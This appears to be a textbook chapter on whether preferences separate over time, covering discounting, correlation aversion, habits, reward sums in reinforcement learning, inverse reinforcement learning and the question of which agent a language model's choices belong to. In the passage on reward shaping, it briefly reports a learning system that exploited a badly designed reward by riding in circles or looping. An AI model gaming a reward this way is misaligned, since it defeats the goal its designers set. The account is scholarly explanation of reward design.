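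A taste for variety violates the assumption that preferences separate over time. Suppose Mira is planning her dinners for Monday and Tuesday. She prefers Thai then Italian to Italian twice, and Italian then Thai to Thai twice. So she wants Thai on Monday if Tuesday's dinner is Italian, but Italian on Monday if Tuesday's dinner is Thai. Her ranking of Monday's dinners therefore depends on what she will eat on Tuesday. Her preferences can still be complete and transitive, since she may rank both mixed plans above both repetitive ones.

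### Stationarity, dynamic consistency and the sure-thing principle

Preferences can be separable over time without being stationary, although the two conditions are easy to confuse. Stationarity is a condition on delay. If two plans start with the same first period, a person with stationary preferences ranks them the same way after that period is removed and everything else moves one period earlier. Suppose Leo values a dollar at 1 if he gets it today, 0.8 tomorrow, 0.5 in 30 days and 0.48 in 31 days. He prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow (100 against 88), but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (52.8 against 50). His preferences are not stationary, since delaying both payments by 30 days reverses his ranking. They are still separable, because the value of each payment to him does not depend on any other payment.

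A person is dynamically consistent if they still want to follow their plan when the time comes. If Leo applies the same weights afresh each day, he will plan to wait for the $110 but then, 30 days later, take the $100 instead. Mira can plan Thai for Monday and Italian for Tuesday and still want Italian on Tuesday, as long as she remembers Monday's dinner. So neither separability nor dynamic consistency implies the other.

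Savage's sure-thing principle is also a kind of separability, but across chance events instead of periods. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) note that Savage used the principle informally to motivate two of his postulates, and that most decision theorists now identify it with only one of them. Under that postulate, if two options give the same result whenever an event does not occur, the person's ranking of them does not depend on what that result is.

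Separability across events has the same form as separability over time, but it is easier to defend. Mira will eat both dinners, so the first can spoil her appetite for the second. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1952 that because a coin cannot land both heads and tails, the prize for tails cannot affect how good the prize for heads is in this way. Allais would have disagreed, but even someone who accepts Samuelson's argument can want variety from one dinner to the next, which violates separability over time.

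### From separability to a sum

Economists usually express separability by giving each period its own utility function and adding the results:

U(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u_T(x_T).

No such sum can represent Mira's preferences. Her first preference requires u₁(Thai) + u₂(Italian) > u₁(Italian) + u₂(Italian), so u₁(Thai) > u₁(Italian). Her second requires u₁(Italian) + u₂(Thai) > u₁(Thai) + u₂(Thai), so u₁(Italian) > u₁(Thai).

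Any agent who ranks sequences by a sum of this kind has separable preferences, because whatever two sequences have in common cancels out. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a converse in 1960. His result applies when at least three periods matter to the agent, the options vary continuously, as amounts of money do, and the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Under these conditions, if the ranking within every group of periods does not depend on what happens in the remaining periods, some sum of per-period utilities represents the preferences. These utilities are unique except for the choice of a shared unit and a separate zero point for each period.

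Ten periods form 1,022 groups that leave at least one period out, so checking every group would be a lot of work. Terence Gorman showed in 1968 that far fewer checks are enough. If two overlapping groups are each separable from the rest, and every period matters, then their union, their overlap and the parts they do not share are also separable. An analyst who finds that all nine pairs of adjacent periods are separable, from 1 and 2 up to 9 and 10, can therefore infer that every other group is too.

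Tjalling Koopmans studied sequences without an end. In work published between 1960 and 1972, he showed that separability and stationarity, together with some technical conditions, lead to the standard discounted sum

u(x₁) + βu(x₂) + β²u(x₃) + …,

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Separability accounts for the sum. Stationarity accounts for the use of one function u in every period and for the constant rate at which the weights shrink.

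With only two periods, separability is too weak to guarantee a sum. It requires only that the ranking of outcomes in each period stay the same whatever happens in the other, and anyone who always wants more money in each period satisfies it. Suppose Nina receives x now and y next year, and scores the pair as x + y plus the smaller of the two, because she likes her income to be steady. She always wants more in each year, but no sum represents her preferences:

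- She is indifferent between (1, 1) and (3, 0), which both score 3.
- She is indifferent between (3, 2) and (5, 1), which both score 7.
- If a sum represented her preferences, adding these two equations and cancelling the shared terms would make (1, 2) and (5, 0) equally good. But (1, 2) scores 4 and (5, 0) scores 5.

To represent preferences over two periods as a sum, we have to assume directly that indifferences combine in this way (the Thomsen condition). With three or more periods, the condition follows from separability, because an analyst can use period 3 to measure changes in the other two. The analyst can ask how much extra in period 3 would make up for a given loss in period 1 or period 2, and separability ensures that the answer for one of them does not depend on the level of the other.

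### A test with coin tosses

As Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes, most derivations of discounting concern sequences whose outcomes are certain. Gambles allow a stricter test. Let 10 be a good outcome and 0 a bad one, and suppose that a coin toss settles what happens in two periods:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 10, then 10 | 0, then 0 |
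| Apart | 10, then 0 | 0, then 10 |

Both gambles give an even chance of 10 in the first period and an even chance of 10 in the second. They differ only in whether the good outcomes come together. An agent who maximises the expected value of a sum of utilities values the first gamble at

½[u₁(10) + u₂(10)] + ½[u₁(0) + u₂(0)],

and the second at

½[u₁(10) + u₂(0)] + ½[u₁(0) + u₂(10)].

These contain the same four terms, so the agent is indifferent, whatever the utility functions are. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states the general result that agents with additive preferences are indifferent to any change in how outcomes in different periods depend on each other, as long as the probabilities within each period stay the same.

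An agent who values the square root of the total prefers the second gamble, which guarantees one good period. For this agent, the first gamble is worth ½√20 + ½√0, or about 2.24, and the second is worth √10, or about 3.16, because its total is 10 either way. Economists call this preference correlation aversion.

The same agent ranks sure sequences by the sum of their payoffs, so its ranking is separable for sure sequences but not for gambles. An analyst who tested only sure sequences would miss the failure of separability. If the first period brings 0, the agent prefers a sure 4 in the second period to an even chance of 10 or nothing (expected utility 2 against 1.58). If the first period brings 100, the agent prefers the gamble (10.24 against 10.20).

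An agent can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to time. Suppose an agent adds up the amounts but gives the better result of a coin toss a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5. That agent values the first gamble at 0.4 × 20, or 8, and the second at 10. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, show that distorted probabilities of this kind can produce either aversion to correlation or a liking for it. A failure therefore shows that the agent does not maximise an expected sum, but not whether the agent departs from taking expectations, from adding over time, or from both.

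### How people respond to correlated outcomes

In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility, and Correlation Aversion*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2018) gave a version of this test to 413 people chosen to represent the adult population of Denmark. In a typical question, one lottery paid 3,850 kroner at one date and 100 at another, with chance deciding which came first. The other paid 3,850 at both dates or 100 at both. The chance of the large payment at both dates started at 10 per cent and rose by 10 points with each question. Other tasks measured how impatient the same people were and how cautious they were about gambles paid immediately.

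Andersen and colleagues needed all three kinds of task because their model assigns each person an overall value of

(D₁u(x₁) + D₂u(x₂))^(1−η) / (1−η),

where D₁ and D₂ are discount factors and u measures the utility of money at a single date. If η is 0, this is an ordinary discounted sum. If η is positive, the person is averse to correlation. The estimate was 0.32, reliably different from 0. At even odds of 3,850 or 100 kroner at both dates, the model implies that people would give up about 1,522 kroner of the average total payout in exchange for certainty, and correlation aversion accounts for 612 kroner of that.

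Rohde and Yu wanted a measure that did not depend on a formula for utility. They asked 256 students in Rotterdam how much money today would be worth as much to them as a lottery with two payments, for instance one today and one in four weeks. Each payment was either €5 or €10, and the two were always equal, always different or independent of each other. Students priced each lottery separately, so nothing drew their attention to the comparison. On average, they valued the lottery with different payments more than the one with equal payments, and the gap was 6 to 8 per cent of the value of the lottery with independent payments.

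Students varied considerably around this average. Rohde and Yu found that 31 to 39 per cent were averse to correlation, 31 to 46 per cent were neutral and 21 to 31 per cent liked it, depending on the dates and the pair of lotteries compared. Some of the neutral students may have had a slight preference that the method could not detect, because the sums on the price list rose in steps of €1 and the average difference was no more than €1.

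The results also cast doubt on expected utility. Any expected-utility maximiser values the independent lottery exactly halfway between the other two (2.70 in the square-root example), so someone who dislikes positive correlation should like negative correlation to the same extent. Only 32 to 42 per cent of students showed the same attitude to correlation in both comparisons. Careless pricing could explain part of this, because a student who priced the independent lottery too high would seem to dislike both positive and negative correlation.

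*Intertemporal Consumption with Risk* (Lanier, Miao and colleagues, 2024) also assumed no formula for utility, and found that people widely violated the indifference that a discounted sum requires. Together, the three experiments make it hard to believe that most people rank dated payments by an expected discounted sum.

It is less clear what these experiments imply about how people want their lives to go, because all three paid money, which people can save. Suppose someone's utility is the sum of the square roots of their consumption in each period, and they can save and borrow freely without interest. In the coin-toss test, the first gamble lets them consume 10 in each period or nothing in either, with an expected utility of 3.16. The second lets them consume 5 in each period for certain, with a utility of 4.47. They therefore prefer the second gamble, although their preferences over consumption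 are separable. Andersen and colleagues assume that their subjects could not move money freely between dates. Saving is a less convincing explanation for Rohde and Yu's students, since a few euros hardly change what a person can spend over a lifetime. The students may have judged their winnings as a package, which is also different from having a view about good and bad periods of life.

### Habits

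Evidence about habits concerns consumption more directly. In a common model, a person's utility in each period depends on c − hk, where c is what they consume now, k is what they consumed in the previous period, and h measures the strength of the habit. If h is 0, past consumption doesn't affect current utility.

Suppose that utility each month is the square root of c − hk, where c is daily spending that month, k is daily spending the month before, and h is 0.4. A woman is choosing between spending $50 a day this month and next, and spending $41 a day this month and $60 next month. If she spent $50 a day last month, she prefers the uneven plan (total utility of 11.19 against 10.95). If she spent $100 a day last month, she prefers the even plan (8.64 against 7.60), because $41 is only $1 above hk. Her ranking of the plans therefore depends on last month's spending, even though it is the same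 under both.

Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, collected 597 estimates of habit strength from 81 studies and found a mean of 0.4. Studies of whole economies gave 0.6 on average, and studies of individual households only 0.1. The gap was still 0.5 after Havranek and colleagues controlled for 30 differences between the studies. The household figure is more relevant to an analyst who wants to know what a particular person prefers, and it suggests that the assumption that preferences separate over time is often roughly right for total spending.

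Household estimates also vary. *Habit Formation and Keeping Up with the Joneses*, a study of credit-card holders in the United States, estimated the effect of a household's own past consumption at 0.503 and the effect of a reference group's consumption at 0.290. Only the first figure is evidence against separability over time, because the second concerns other people's consumption.

### What the assumption makes possible

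Ten periods with five possible outcomes each make 9,765,625 sequences. If the utility of a sequence is the sum of its per-period utilities, an analyst can rank all of them from 50 numbers. The analyst can estimate these numbers from short-run choices, by finding out how the person ranks the outcomes of one period while the others stay fixed, and how much they would give up in one period for a gain in another. The person doesn't have to answer questions about a whole life, which would be hard to answer well.

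If separability fails, the inferred preferences can be badly wrong. An analyst who observes Mira only when Tuesday's dinner is Italian will record that she prefers Thai on Monday. If the analyst treats this as a general preference, they will recommend Thai on Monday even when Thai is already booked for Tuesday, the one case where she wants Italian on Monday. More observations of the same kind would make the analyst more confident without correcting the mistake.

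Correlation between outcomes at different dates creates a similar problem for decisions about pensions, careers and health. Two jobs might offer equal odds of a good year at every date, but in one a single early event makes every year good or every year bad, while in the other good and bad years alternate. An analyst who adds up expected utilities year by year will rate the jobs equally. Rohde and Yu conclude that attitudes to risk at single dates are not enough to determine lifetime decisions.

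Assuming additivity can also distort measurements of other traits. *Dynamic Programming* explains that in an additive model, the curvature of u must represent both how much a person dislikes risk and how willing they are to shift consumption between dates. When Andersen and colleagues set η to 0, their estimate of people's yearly discount rate fell from 11.4 to 7.7 per cent, and the estimated curvature of u rose from 0.35 to 0.55. An analyst who assumed additivity would have thought these Danes more patient and more cautious about single gambles than the fuller model implies.

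### Whether a violation is a mistake

Mira does not seem to have made a mistake. She knows what both dinners taste like, has not miscalculated anything, and would probably still want variety after further thought. Ferreira's diner, who has fish one day and pasta the next, is content with both choices for the same reason. If anything, the more familiar error is to ignore the connection between periods. Someone who books a concert for every night of the week because each looked worth attending on its own may regret it partway through the week.

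In "Well-Being and Time" (1991), David Velleman makes a similar argument about whole lives. He compares a life that begins badly and steadily improves with one that begins well and steadily declines. Most people think the improving life is better, even if both contain equally good moments in reverse order. This alone does not refute separability, because an agent who adds up the value of each year, giving more weight to later years, will also prefer the improving life, and such an agent's preferences are separable.

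Another of Velleman's examples is harder to represent as a sum. A person has ten troubled years of marriage. In one version, the person divorces, remarries at once and is happy. In the other, the same marriage becomes happy. The years may be equally pleasant in both versions, but in the second the early trouble contributed to the later happiness, and Velleman thinks this makes the life better. If so, the value of a period depends on its relation to other periods, and we cannot find the value of the whole life by adding up values assigned to each period in isolation.

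One reply is to describe the periods more fully, so that "trouble that later proves worthwhile" and "trouble that leads nowhere" count as different outcomes and can have different utilities. John Broome discusses this way of building a pattern into the descriptions of its parts, though he regards separability across times as less secure than separability across chance events. This raises the same difficulty as Joe's "cake at the front". If the descriptions are detailed enough, any ranking of sequences can be represented as a sum of the periods' utilities. But the analyst can then no longer learn the value of a period without knowing the rest of the life, so assuming separability is no longer useful.

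Correlation aversion is less clear-cut. Wanting to be sure of at least one good period is a sensible reason for it, but Savage's test is whether people keep the preference after thinking it through, and none of the experiments on correlation gave them that opportunity. Rohde and Yu did vary the wording. Some students read the odds for each date separately, which makes the correlation easy to overlook, and others read the possible sequences. Correlation aversion was not detectably stronger in either group, so it is probably not just an effect of the wording.

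Aversion to correlated outcomes might still depend on attention. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) describes a decision-maker who shifts attention between dates when evaluating a sequence. Depending on one parameter, this person can be averse to correlated outcomes or seek them. If this is why people are averse to correlation, an analyst might want to discard their choices as products of limited attention. But the analyst would need to know how a person should divide attention between good and bad years, and given the argument about Joe at the mirror, there may be no neutral answer.

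### Preferences as a total of rewards

Computer scientists face the same question when they specify a goal for a learning system. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high total reward. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state with certain probabilities. The reward depends only on the current state and action, and the system's objective is the expected value of

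R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where γ is a fixed discount factor. This is Koopmans's discounted sum with rewards in place of utilities.

Pitis asked in 2019 whether a rational agent's preferences must take this form. The objects of preference in that paper are prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from then on. Four of the seven axioms are versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The others require the agent to ignore actions that it will never be in a position to take, to be dynamically consistent, and to give the very distant future little influence. Pitis proved that preferences satisfying the axioms have the form

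U(now) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(next),

where s is the current state and a the action. The discount Γ can vary with the state and action, and can even exceed 1 for a while.

A discount that varies with the action is enough to break separability. Suppose action a earns 1 and has a discount of 0.5, while action b earns nothing and has a discount of 0.9. If the future is worth 2, a is better (2 against 1.8). If the future is worth 4, b is better (3.6 against 3). So an agent can satisfy all seven axioms, including dynamic consistency, even though its ranking of today's actions depends on what comes afterwards.

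Pitis illustrates the limits of a fixed discount with an agent that walks forever along a cliff that has three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back. Pitis also assigns values to several routes with jumps, and nothing about the assignment looks irrational. But if the discount is fixed at 0.9, the rewards that fit the values of the high path and those routes give the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The reversal occurs for every fixed discount below 1.

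The same paper shows why such failures are hard to detect. For any fixed discount, some reward function keeps the agent's best policy optimal and gives it the right value, though it may rank worse policies incorrectly. An analyst watching an agent that always acts optimally, whether a person or a trained system, can therefore explain its behaviour by a standard total reward even if its preferences do not have that form.

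Combining goals can cause trouble even if each goal has the standard form. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) considers an agent who cares about work and play. A day of play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two totals:

| Plan | Value |
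|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, plays again, and ends up with the worst plan. Leo has this problem, but Mira does not. On the first day, each plan's value is a sum over days, so the preferences are separable. They are not stationary, because play loses value with delay faster than work does.

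Pitis proves that if goals can have different discount factors, a combined preference must let rewards depend on the past in order to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, be dynamically consistent, and be indifferent whenever every separate goal is. The remedy is to shrink each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. On the second day, playing before starting work is then worth 2.68 and working at once is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to the plan. This requires storing only one extra number for each goal. Pitis also notes the drawback that the first day's preferences then govern all later days, even if the agent's priorities change.

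A total of rewards can represent far more preferences if the reward at each step may depend on everything so far. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) shows that, in tasks of limited length with finitely many actions and observations, an expected total of such rewards represents an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This is possible because the reward can be zero at every step until the last, where it equals the utility of the whole sequence. Such a total allows periods to interact in any way, so representing preferences with one is no evidence that they are separable.

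| What the reward may depend on | Preferences that a total can represent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The current outcome, with a fixed discount | Separable and stationary | Koopmans's discounted sum |
| The current outcome and the date | Separable | Work and play, seen from the first day |
| The current outcome and a summary of the past | Some that are not separable | Mira, if the summary includes her last dinner |
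| The whole history | Any that satisfy the four axioms | The square root of the total |

Colaço Carr and colleagues also show that an agent can have a best policy even when no reward function represents its preferences. Suppose a delivery company always prefers the route with fewer expected accidents, and compares speed only if two routes tie. This violates continuity, because no gain in speed makes up for even a tiny increase in expected accidents. No total of rewards represents the company's ranking, but the company can still find a best policy by working backwards from the last step. The proof requires preferences to be complete and to satisfy a weak version of independence, so it does not cover someone like Ana, who cannot rank law against music.

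A reward that depends on the whole history is general but impractical, since the number of possible histories grows with every step. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how much of the past an agent has to remember. The agent can treat two histories as one if they lead to the same current state, it values every possible continuation equally after both, and this remains true after any further step the two share. If the agent's preferences satisfy a set of axioms, including completeness and dynamic consistency, grouping histories this way gives the smallest memory from which it can evaluate plans step by step.

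Haskell also assumes weak separability, which is much less demanding than separability over time. It requires the agent's ranking of risks to future utility to be independent of current consumption, but lets current consumption change how much utility a future meal or income will bring, so the model allows for habits. The agent who values the square root of the total needs to remember only the total so far, and the woman with the spending habit needs to remember only what she spent last month. An analyst who knew which facts about the past mattered could still learn such preferences from short-run choices, by observing the choices separately for each past total or each level of last month's spending.

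## What a learned policy's behaviour reveals about its preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a system's reward function from its behaviour, rather than using a known reward function to work out how the system should behave. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to train machines from demonstrations and to find out which reward a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising.

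### From behaviour to a reward function

The analyst starts with a record of states and actions, such as a car's positions and the turns its driver took. The analyst also needs to know how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and usually a discount factor. The analyst then chooses a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent gets from its rewards to its actions, and infers a reward function, or a set of them, under which the model would produce the recorded behaviour.

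Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

The simplest behavioural model assumes that the agent always takes the best action. Most methods allow some randomness. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, plus the discounted value of everything expected to follow. The agent then takes action a with probability

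e^(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ e^(Q(s, b)/σ),

where the sum runs over every available action b, and σ sets the amount of randomness. This is the logit model from the ten-choice example, applied to long-run values. If a robot goes left 90 per cent of the time and right 10 per cent, the long-run value of left exceeds that of right by σ ln 9, or about 2.2σ. The analyst learns this difference but not the two values themselves, and still has to work out how much of it comes from immediate reward.

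As Rawat and Rust show, economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula separately and interpret it differently. Economists usually assume the person always picks the best action but cares about some things the analyst can't see. Many computer scientists assume the agent values unpredictability for its own sake. A third approach uses a very similar formula but treats the randomness as error. So when the robot goes right, it may have an unseen reason or be making a mistake, and the formula fits both.

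### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even an analyst who knows exactly how an agent plans will find many reward functions that fit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of them. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential. Then, for every move from s to a new state s′, add to the reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

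where γ is the discount factor. In each state, this changes the long-run value of every action by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. Designers use this method, known as potential-based shaping, to help systems learn faster.

Klassen (2016), in a lecture on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle on a track with four positions and a goal just beyond the fourth. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, every other move gives −1, and there is no discounting. A designer might try to help by adding 3 to the reward for each forward move before the last. But moving forward and then back would then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle would get more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a system that was rewarded for riding towards its goal, with no penalty for riding away, similarly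 learned to ride in circles.

Shaping avoids this problem. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9, forward moves gain 3 and backward moves lose 3:

| Route from the first position | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 |
| Forward, back, then straight to the goal | 95 | 104 |
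| Forward and back forever | Loses 2 each time | Loses 2 each time |

Every route to the goal gains 9, so the routes' ranking stays the same. An analyst who watches the agent ride the bicycle straight to the goal can't tell whether the agent dislikes every move before the last, or likes moving forward and strongly dislikes moving back.

The difference matters if the environment changes. Suppose that a backward move from the fourth position now takes the bicycle to the first, and that each action in each position still earns the same reward as before. Under the original rewards, the bicycle should still go straight to the goal. Under the shaped rewards, each lap of three forward moves and one backward move earns 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2, so it should go around forever. Rawat and Rust's general result is that reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour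 in another.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, when nothing more is known about the environment, the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour are shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Behaviour in a particular environment may leave more undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that it doesn't determine the rewards in situations the agent never reaches. If the bicycle never visits a side road, its record contains no evidence about the rewards there.

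### Assumptions and data that narrow the possibilities

More data of the same kind will not remove this ambiguity. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, two reward functions that differ only by shaping produce the same data, so no method can distinguish them using that data alone.

Choice probabilities alone don't determine an agent's rewards. A robot with ten states and three actions in each has 30 rewards, but its choice probabilities contain only 20 independent numbers, because the three in each state must add up to 1. Economists often supply the missing ten by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. In a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, for example, researchers assumed that readers who quit get a reward of zero from then on. If such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards can fit the behaviour perfectly but lead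 to wrong predictions of what people will do when prices change.

Rawat and Rust review several alternatives:

| What the analyst adds | What the analyst can then infer |
|---|---|
| The reward for one action in every state | The remaining rewards |
| Behaviour in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects | The rewards, up to a constant |
| Behaviour of experts who plan over different lengths of time | The rewards and the discount factors |
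| The rewards themselves, such as 1 for winning a game of tennis and 0 for losing | The player's beliefs about where to serve |

The last row comes from a 2025 study of professional tennis players, which also needed assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs. Sometimes the analyst does not need to identify a unique reward function, because every reward function that fits the data leads to the same prediction about the change in question.

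These methods still depend on a behavioural model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) relaxes this requirement by using several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, it finds the reward functions compatible with how far their behaviour falls short of the best behaviour, then keeps the functions compatible with every demonstrator. The analyst needs some information about the size of each shortfall, but doesn't have to specify how each demonstrator goes wrong.

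### Separating goals from planning errors

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every behavioural model of a person will be wrong to some extent, since a complete one would require solving much of psychology. They cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model reduced them. It would therefore help to infer from the agent's behaviour how it plans, as well as its reward.

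Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an agent's preferences can't be inferred from its behaviour alone. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit an observed policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy.

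Suppose that a robot goes left at every junction. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| Competent: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Inverted: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Habit: goes left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

On the first explanation, the robot is getting what it wants. On the second, it would be better off going right but gets every decision wrong. On the third, it has no goal. More generally, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

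Watching the robot for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Changing the environment can reduce the ambiguity due to shaping, but if the robot also goes left at every new junction, all three explanations still fit.

The three explanations agree about what the robot will do, but disagree about whether turning it round would help it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, contrasts this with physics, where it may not matter which of two theories we use if they make the same predictions about everything. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show how badly someone trying to help could do. If the helper knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible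 loss.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the same facts, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function.

Any explanation that fits lets us produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. But the three explanations in the table are hardly any longer than that description. The explanation with the competent planner needs only a short rule for picking the highest reward and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, and the habit needs even less. All three are therefore close to the simplest explanation possible, whatever the policy is.

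We can also reverse the goal by changing the signs of all the rewards and adding an instruction to the planner to change the signs back. The policy stays the same and the program is only slightly longer, so we can't rely on simplicity to tell a person's actual goals from their exact opposites.

These results assume a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short. Without this assumption, someone could design a language that gives any explanation they favour a short code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that an explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the three in the table. It would have to specify the strength of every human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

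The argument doesn't depend entirely on this further claim. The shortest description of a chess program may well be the goal of winning plus a method of searching for good moves. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the others, but equal simplicity would still not show that the program wants to win.

### The same problem in economics

Economists face this problem whenever they divide choices into mistakes and expressions of preference. In the ten-choice example, the swaps rule selected the ranking a, b, c because only three choices went against it. The same choices could have come from someone who ranked the options c, b, a and chose the worse one seven times out of ten. Apesteguia and Ballester exclude this possibility by assuming that people choose the better of two options at least as often as the worse one, which is reasonable but can't be confirmed from the choices.

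Savage's first answers to the Allais problem are similarly ambiguous. They could have come from a careful reasoner who values certainty or from an expected-utility maximiser who reasoned badly.

Economists can look beyond the choices, as Bernheim and colleagues did when they asked people to fill in a table with the chances and prizes. But these answers are also behaviour, and they help only if we assume that someone who writes down the wrong chances probably used them to decide. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what counts as approximately rational, or about which goals are likely, normative assumptions. They think people must share many of them, because people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong. They hope researchers can find a small set of these assumptions from which a machine could infer the rest using data.

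### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) made assumptions of this kind in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* and inferred preferences and biases at the same time. Their agents walk around a small map looking for lunch, with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop.

Alice sets off towards the café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and goes in for a donut. A longer route would have avoided it, and another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started, so her path looks inefficient whichever food she prefers. Beth takes the longer route and reaches the café.

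Both paths make sense if the agents discount hyperbolically. In the model, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how strongly the agent discounts. Alice prefers the café from a distance, but at the door of the donut shop she prefers the donut because it is immediate. She is "naive", meaning that she does not foresee this change, while Beth is "sophisticated", so she foresees it and avoids the temptation.

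The algorithm compares many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, value of k, amount of randomness, and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). It calculates how likely each agent would be to take the observed path, then combines this with a prior (probabilities assigned before seeing the data) to calculate how probable each explanation is. For Beth's path, one alternative is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop was closed.

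In another test, an agent went to the donut shop twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split.

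Several assumptions make these conclusions possible:

- The agent can go wrong only through false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and randomness. More randomness moves its choices towards a coin toss but never reverses them, so the model excludes an inverted planner from the start.
- Each restaurant has an immediate utility and a delayed one, which allows a donut to be tempting at first and disappointing later.
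- The prior allows for a lot of randomness. When Evans and colleagues made high randomness less probable in advance, the probability that the agent preferred the café rose above 0.59.
- What the agent "prefers" is whatever has the higher utility before discounting.

The last assumption is the most open to dispute. At the door of the donut shop, Alice ranks the donut first. An analyst who says that she really prefers the café is favouring the ranking she had at a distance, much as Hausman favoured what Joe preferred at the mirror. This may be right, but Alice's path does not show which ranking is her real preference.

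Evans and colleagues tested the algorithm against people's judgements. This comparison can show that the algorithm shares people's assumptions, but not that those assumptions are correct, and they hope to find a better standard. Another approach is to learn the planner from data instead of listing biases. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 attempt at this ran into significant practical difficulties.

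### Which agent a language model's choices belong to

With a person or a robot, the analyst usually knows whose choices to record. With a language model, this is less clear. A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, and the same weights can produce a cautious accountant or a reckless gambler, depending on the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review several candidates for the agent, if there is one. The choice determines which decisions an analyst can combine:

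| Candidate | Decisions that belong to the same agent |
|---|---|
| The weights | Everything the model does under any prompt |
| A character | Everything the model does while playing that character |
| A single run | Everything the model does in one conversation |

Suppose the accountant turns down a gamble that the gambler accepts. These choices conflict if the agent is the weights, but both characters may be consistent if each is a separate agent. So the analyst has to decide whether the prompt is a frame that influences a single agent or part of what defines the agent. Joe's "cake at the front" raised the same question about options.

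Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. The weights alone are a poor candidate for what we talk to because they behave so differently across contexts. The hardware isn't much better, since a conversation can move between computers in different states and each computer handles many conversations.

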